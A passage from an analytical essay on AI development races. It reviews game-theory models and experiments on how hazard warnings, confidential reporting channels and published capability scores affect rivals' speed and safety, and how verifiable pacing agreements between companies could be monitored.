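Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose more when the rival accelerates. With b = 1, about 6 per cent of advanced laboratories that have proof of a hazard issue a warning, compared with 13 per cent of the others. After a warning, the rival therefore believes there is a 40 per cent rather than a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced, even though it fully accepts that the hazard is real.

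A subsidy for warnings raises b. An increase from 1 to 2 doubles both the number of warnings from each kind of laboratory and the chance that each warning prompts the rival to accelerate, so acceleration becomes four times as common. If the rival still accelerated after only 36 per cent of warnings, more of the advanced laboratories would issue them, and the rival's belief that the sender is advanced would rise to 54 per cent. The rival therefore accelerates more often, which discourages some advanced laboratories until its belief returns to 40 per cent. An official who checked only the accuracy of warnings and how advanced their senders were would see no change, even though the race had intensified.

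A confidential channel has the opposite effect on the race. Suppose a laboratory can report to defenders without the rival knowing, but gets a benefit of only 1.8 instead of 2 because the report reaches fewer of them. An advanced laboratory will go public only if the expected loss from acceleration, 2x, is no more than the 0.2 it would lose by reporting privately. In equilibrium, x is therefore 0.1, so the rival accelerates after 10 per cent of public warnings instead of 71 per cent.

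With a confidential channel available, about half of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately, and the rest report publicly. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 40 per cent. If it were lower, the rival would stop accelerating and nobody would need the private channel. Reporting also increases, from 11 to 36 per cent of advanced laboratories with proof and from 26 to 38 per cent of the others. In Ding's own example, adding a confidential channel reduced accident risk more than six times as much as public warnings alone did.

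Forcing every laboratory to publish its findings would stop laboratories from choosing which ones to withhold, but the rival would then put the chance of an advanced laboratory at 60 per cent and would always accelerate. In this model, mandatory reporting is therefore less likely to intensify a race if the reports are confidential.

### When warnings make an accident less likely

Suppose the defenders' response lowers the probability of an accident by σ, and the rival's acceleration raises it by d. On average, a warning changes the probability by d × x − σ.

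Suppose the laboratory would lose L in an accident and has no other reason to warn. The defenders' response lowers its expected loss by Lσ, and acceleration raises it by Ldx. Since the laboratory also has to pay k and may lose business to the rival, it will warn only if Lσ is greater than Ldx. This requires σ to be greater than dx, so any warning it chooses to give lowers the risk of an accident.

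An outside reward s removes this guarantee, because the laboratory may then warn even if dx is greater than σ. The table continues the example with L = 25, σ = 2 percentage points and d = 4 points. The last column averages over all laboratories with proof of a hazard, including those that stay silent.

| Reward, s | Total benefit, b | Rival accelerates | Change in accident risk per warning | Average change per proven hazard |
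|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 18% | −1.29 points | −0.055 points |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 25% | −1.00 points | −0.060 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36% | −0.57 points | −0.049 points |
| 1.5 | 2 | 71% | +0.86 points | +0.147 points |

A small reward helps because a laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others, so it warns too rarely on its own. Larger rewards produce more warnings, but they also make the rival accelerate so often that the risk eventually rises. Offering the same reward for confidential warnings would prevent this, because raising the reward would not change the difference between the two channels, and that difference limits how often the rival accelerates.

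Publicity can also be a reward for issuing a warning. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports the OpenAI chief executive's complaint about the April announcement. Altman runs a competitor, but if he was even partly right, Anthropic's willingness to warn does not by itself show that the warning reduced risk. The guarantee can also fail if a warning mainly protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival speeds up and endangers other people.

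### How closely the model fits Mythos

Anthropic's warning included capability scores, unlike the warning Ding analyzes. If a rival knows for certain that a laboratory is advanced, the rival always accelerates, and in the example with b = 2 an advanced laboratory would never warn. Anthropic may have published anyway because it had little left to hide. The leak had already revealed a much stronger model with serious cybersecurity risks, and OpenAI's model was nearly finished. The announcement is therefore a poor test of Ding's main idea, that the decision to warn can by itself reveal progress.

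The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to announce it. GPT-5.5's results suggest that OpenAI, at least, was close enough to compete. A developer much further behind might have reacted differently.

Ding's model also has only one rival, while Anthropic had several. Ding shows that if rivals' costs of accelerating vary, subsidies still increase both warnings and acceleration, but the rival's belief rises slightly instead of staying fixed. This extension does not cover rivals that respond to one another. For example, Google might speed up after a warning because it expects OpenAI to do so, even if neither would have reacted alone. On the other hand, Ding lets the laboratory choose what to reveal, while many race models fix in advance whether competitors know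 the gap between them.

Nobody has measured the model's quantities for real companies. Ding suggests comparing voluntary warnings with confidential records of every hazard found, which an oversight body could hold. Ding also suggests comparing rivals' actions with the schedules they had before the warning. In OpenAI's case, this second comparison would rule out GPT-5.5's pretraining as a response to the warning.

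### Coordinated disclosure in practice

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a confidential system for reporting AI capabilities that could cause serious harm but might also help defenders. It was loosely based on the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Developers, independent researchers and others who found such a capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the capability became public.

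O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements. They also wanted a lead agency for each kind of risk. They found that companies had several reasons not to report, and that no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as deception by AI systems. In one of their hypothetical cases, which resembles Project Glasswing, a developer discovers a hacking capability before releasing a model and works with the government to use it to protect critical infrastructure.

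However, their system might not keep reports from rivals. It is meant to give both the government and AI developers an overview of dangerous capabilities. Ding's confidential channel works only if the rival doesn't see the report. Project Glasswing had the same weakness, because its partners included Google, which develops competing models. A coordinator could reduce the problem by describing the danger to other developers without naming the company that found it.

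O'Brien and colleagues hoped to improve federal reporting rules that came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Arrangements between companies and officials now cover parts of their proposal. Anthropic was already briefing the US cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department on Mythos Preview when it announced the model. Since October 2026, it has offered vetted security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models.

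Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) described a case closer to the proposal. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government issued a warning on 2 December 2026, and the companies confirmed three days later that it referred to their findings.

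Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Withholding the dates makes it harder for competitors to tell how far ahead either company is, and the joint statement gives little sign of which one leads. But other developers now know that AI can find flaws in encryption. The two companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

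## Letting rivals see how close they are

In Ding's model, a safety warning can speed up a rival because it suggests a lead that the rival can still close. A published capability score gives rivals that information directly. If companies cut corners on safety when they think a race is close, evaluators might make the race safer by hiding the scores. But a company that can't see its rivals' scores may wrongly fear that they are ahead, and it can't check whether they have kept a promise to slow down.

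### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and finds that more information can make the race more dangerous. In the model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

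Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − E, where E stands for enmity. A team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster when E = 1 and doesn't mind who wins when E = 0.

With two teams, the equilibrium level of safety depends on what they know, though it can never exceed 1.

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ/(2E).
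- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + E).
- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/E and the other team chooses 1 − E times as much.

In the public case, the trailing team can get (1 − E)s by losing to a leader with safety s, so it gains nothing by winning with safety below (1 − E)s. The leader stays in front as long as s is no more than Δ + (1 − E)s, which means its safety can be at most Δ/E. When the gap Δ is small, the leader has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

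The next table gives the risk of disaster in three races with E = 1 and μ = 2, and the average over all possible pairs of capabilities.

| Capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 75% | 60% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Publishing the teams' capabilities makes the first race safer, because the leader learns that it is far enough ahead to take full safety precautions. It makes the second much more dangerous, because the leader would otherwise have assumed that its rival was probably much weaker. In the third, two weak teams both cut safety when they don't know each other's capabilities, and learning that the gap between them is moderate makes the race slightly safer.

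Other values of E and μ can reverse the average result.

| Enmity, E | Range of capability, μ | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing, but an evaluator can't create that situation by withholding scores, because developers test their own models. The realistic choice is therefore between the last two columns. Publication does the most harm when enmity is high and capabilities vary widely. The risk with public capabilities also rises with the number of competitors. With E = 1 and μ = 1, it is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

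A policy that lowers the stakes can therefore make publication safer. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Suppose E and μ are both 1, the winner gives away half its prize, and the teams consider giving money to good causes 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to about 0.56. The risk drops from 67 to 57 per cent if capabilities are private, and to 45 per cent if they are public.

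### When luck can beat a lead

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning at m = 2 and an 88 per cent chance at m = 20.

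Suppose two states can see that they are exactly level. For small reductions, each unit of safety a state gives up raises its chance of winning by m/4 but also makes disaster more likely. In equilibrium, both states choose a safety level of 2/(Em), or full safety (1) if that is lower. With E = 0.9, they choose full safety at m = 2, 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.11 at m = 20. If one state is instead visibly ahead by 1.2 at m = 10, it chooses full safety and the risk of disaster is about 1 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when they are level.

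Disclosure therefore reduces risk-taking in unequal races and increases it in close ones, and decisiveness largely determines which effect is stronger on average. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. In their illustrated case, the two are equally risky at m = 6. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners gives little advantage, so evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. Risk falls more slowly when states can't see each other's capabilities, because most of it comes from weak competitors that were already taking chances.

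Nobody has a good measure of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m rises as a technology becomes more predictable. Between 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily to build a bomb faster. By this reasoning, hiding the gap between AI companies matters more once they can forecast what a given investment will achieve.

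Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare the space race, which became public, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme. The United States learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 that it was behind but close, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had given low priority. South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the theory, but the countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

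The model may also understate the danger of AI races, because its initial version counts only the winner's safety. A company that eventually loses can still cause an accident during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the loser's safety count too, both states invested less in safety, since it slowed each of them just as much but each had less influence on the outcome. They did so regardless of what they knew about each other.

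### Falling behind in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Its main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The highest possible risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each additional round.

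The experimenters registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data.

Players responded most clearly to their opponent's last choice. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Position mattered less. If both players had just chosen Safe, falling one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. The effect of position was barely significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11).

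The effect of position also depended on the player's own last move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same estimates imply that being further ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. So the evidence that falling behind causes unsafe behaviour is weaker than the title suggests.

The experiment also can't show whether hiding the gap would help, because it did not compare players who could see their rival's progress with players who could not. It did not include a disaster that harmed both players, either. Its firmest result is that players copied each other's safety behaviour, which suggests that evaluators should consider what else they publish besides capability. If companies do the same, publishing how a company handles safety could encourage its rivals to show restraint if it is careful, or to cut corners if it is not.

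### Leaderboards that make people work harder

Contest organisers publish rankings partly to spur competitors on. In *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021), Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall found that public leaderboards on Kaggle led, on average, to more submissions and better results. A leaderboard may not help in every contest, since entrants who see they are far behind may give up.

A simple model with two entrants shows when an organiser should hide the scores. Suppose luck works as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race, and an entrant wins with probability p. A little more effort then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even contest and 0.0475 when one entrant has a 95 per cent chance of winning. This value is the same for both entrants, so both try less hard when the gap is wide.

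If half of all contests are even and half are lopsided, and the organiser hides the scores, each entrant responds to the average of the two figures, about 0.149. Hiding the scores moves effort from even contests to lopsided ones. If each extra hour of work is harder than the last by a constant amount, average effort stays the same. If it is harder by a growing amount, hiding the scores raises average effort. When the total burden of the work grows with the cube of effort, for example, entrants put in about 7 per cent more effort without a leaderboard. If each extra hour is harder by a shrinking amount, hiding the scores lowers average effort, so showing them works better for the organiser.

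An organiser who wants the best possible model will welcome the extra effort, but a regulator who fears haste will not. The Kaggle result supports the concern that visible rankings make competitors push harder. It doesn't show that rankings also make competitors take more risks, because Kaggle's entrants had no safety work to skip.

Secrecy about results can also slow competitors by making them more cautious about investing. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) analyses two players who each receive evidence about whether a risky project is worthwhile. If the evidence is private, a player who invests first has to worry that the other held back because of bad news, so both wait longer. For AI companies, this suggests that publishing evidence that a research method works could lead rivals to invest sooner, even if it doesn't show who is ahead.

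### Promises that rivals can check

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two companies that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

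If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where a company would rather stop than continue, even if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

A delay in finding out can destroy this restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, stopping together is worth ten times a company's current yearly profit, and racing until disaster is worth 1.18 times. Stopping alone, without the rival ever noticing, is worth only 0.74. It pays to stop first only if the rival is likely to notice soon enough. If α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, λ the rate of disaster and r the rate at which the company discounts the future, the longest average delay that still makes stopping first worthwhile is

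(λ − α + β) / (rα).

With the paper's values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, all per year), both companies may race until a disaster happens if the delay is longer than 15 years. If the companies cared five times less about the future, the threshold would be three years.

Faster news can also undermine restraint when the companies hardly trust each other. Suppose each sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, they can still agree to stop at the same moment, since waiting to see whether the other stops would take too long. If news arrives faster, each prefers to wait and check, so neither stops. Once the delay falls below about seven months, one company is willing to stop first because the other would soon follow. In this example, the problem arises only when each company puts the chance that its rival would ever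 stop at between roughly 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, faster news does not rule out restraint.

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. More than 1,300 people had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed for a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without being forced to. In this second model, companies can change speed at any time, and safety research advances at a fraction g of their top speed. There is no danger as long as neither company is ahead of safety research. The companies can therefore pace themselves by advancing together at speed g, each threatening to race forever if the other goes faster.

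The threat works only if a company notices that its rival has sped up. Suppose a new model stays hidden inside the company for L years before release. As a multiple of current yearly profit, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If the risk of disaster is a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety research, racing in secret is worth

∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

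The first part is the profit a company earns before its rival notices. The second is its profit afterward, when both are racing and the company still has the lead it built in secret. For example, take α = 1, β = 0.8, g = 0.5, r = 0.3 and λ = 0.3. Pacing is then worth 5, and racing in secret is worth L + 2.5. Each hidden year adds another year's profit, so companies keep pacing only if models stay hidden for no more than 2.5 years.

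The limit depends heavily on how dangerous the companies think racing is.

| Rate of disaster when ahead of safety research, per year | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | pacing fails even without delay |
| 0.15 | 0.6 years |
| 0.20 | 1.2 years |
| 0.30 | 2.5 years |
| 0.45 | 7.1 years |
| 0.50 or more | any |

When companies can see each other's capabilities, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. In this model, racing is also an equilibrium however briefly development stays hidden, so companies that expect each other to race will race. But if danger is moderate and development stays hidden too long, a voluntary slowdown can't last even when both companies would prefer it. The strongest objection to hiding progress is therefore that it could prevent the agreement that would make the race safer.

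### What else secrecy costs

A company that cannot see a rival's progress has to guess, and may guess badly. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief with boasts that he later admitted were a bluff. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 by the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, while the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had built more than a thousand.

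In the first model, such a mistake could greatly increase the risk of disaster. With E = 1, a leader that is ahead by a full point chooses complete safety, and the risk is zero. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. Accurate public scores would correct this mistake, and would increase the risk only if the race really were close.

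Hiding the scores of models already on sale would also achieve little. Rivals can buy access and run their own tests, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. Most customers can't, so they would lose more than the companies they buy from. Regulators also need the scores to enforce laws that apply only above a certain level of capability. The case for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models, because rivals can't test them and customers can't yet choose them.

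### Publishing less, later or to fewer people

An evaluator could publish only large gaps, which tend to calm a race, and keep small ones secret. But companies would learn to interpret the silence. In the first model with μ = 2, the average gap is 0.67. If the evaluator announces every gap of 1 or more, teams that hear nothing can infer that the gap is smaller than 1, and the gap they should expect on average falls to 0.44. They still can't tell whether it is 0.1 or 0.9, so they learn less than they would from exact scores. The evaluator would have to choose the cut-off in advance and apply it every time, or companies would also try to guess why the evaluator had stayed silent.

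A pacing agreement limits speed, so publishing each company's rate of progress suits it better than publishing the company's position. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss on its own code already shows progress this way. Publishing rates hides the gap between companies less well over time, because a rival that knows the gap on one date can add up later progress to estimate the gap on another, provided the companies' measures are comparable.

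A delay hides the current gap only to the extent that the gap has changed since the test. It also gives a company that breaks an agreement more time before anyone notices. In the pacing example with a disaster rate of 0.15, pacing holds only if the total delay is under about seven months. If a model stays inside the company for three months and the evaluator takes another three to publish, the total is just within that limit. Pacing would hold with a one-year delay only if the companies thought racing was considerably more dangerous.

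Giving the results only to a regulator looks more promising. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators such as METR inside companies, so that rivals learn about progress before a model's release. But in their model, a company needs to know only whether its rival has broken the agreement. A regulator could therefore examine every company's internal models and announce only whether all of them had kept to the agreed pace. Rivals would not learn who was ahead or by how much. This would work much like Ding's confidential channel for hazard reports.

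The announcement would have to be very reliable, because a false alarm could start the race the announcement was meant to prevent. If the regulator checked every month and wrongly reported a violation 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 11 per cent in a year and 45 per cent in five. The regulator could reduce false alarms by ignoring small violations, but companies could then exceed the limit slightly.

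Current measurements may not be precise enough for this. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions. If an agreement had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its old pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether the company had broken it. Adding enough noise to hide a single developer's results, as differential privacy would require, would make violations even harder to detect.

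A regulator also needs the trust of every competitor. American companies might accept the word of an American agency, but a Chinese company would have little reason to, and Chinese officials might refuse to let American inspectors examine unreleased models. Governments could ask inspectors from both countries to agree on each announcement. If the governments could not agree on inspectors, they would have to choose between publishing more detailed results and relying on promises that nobody could check.
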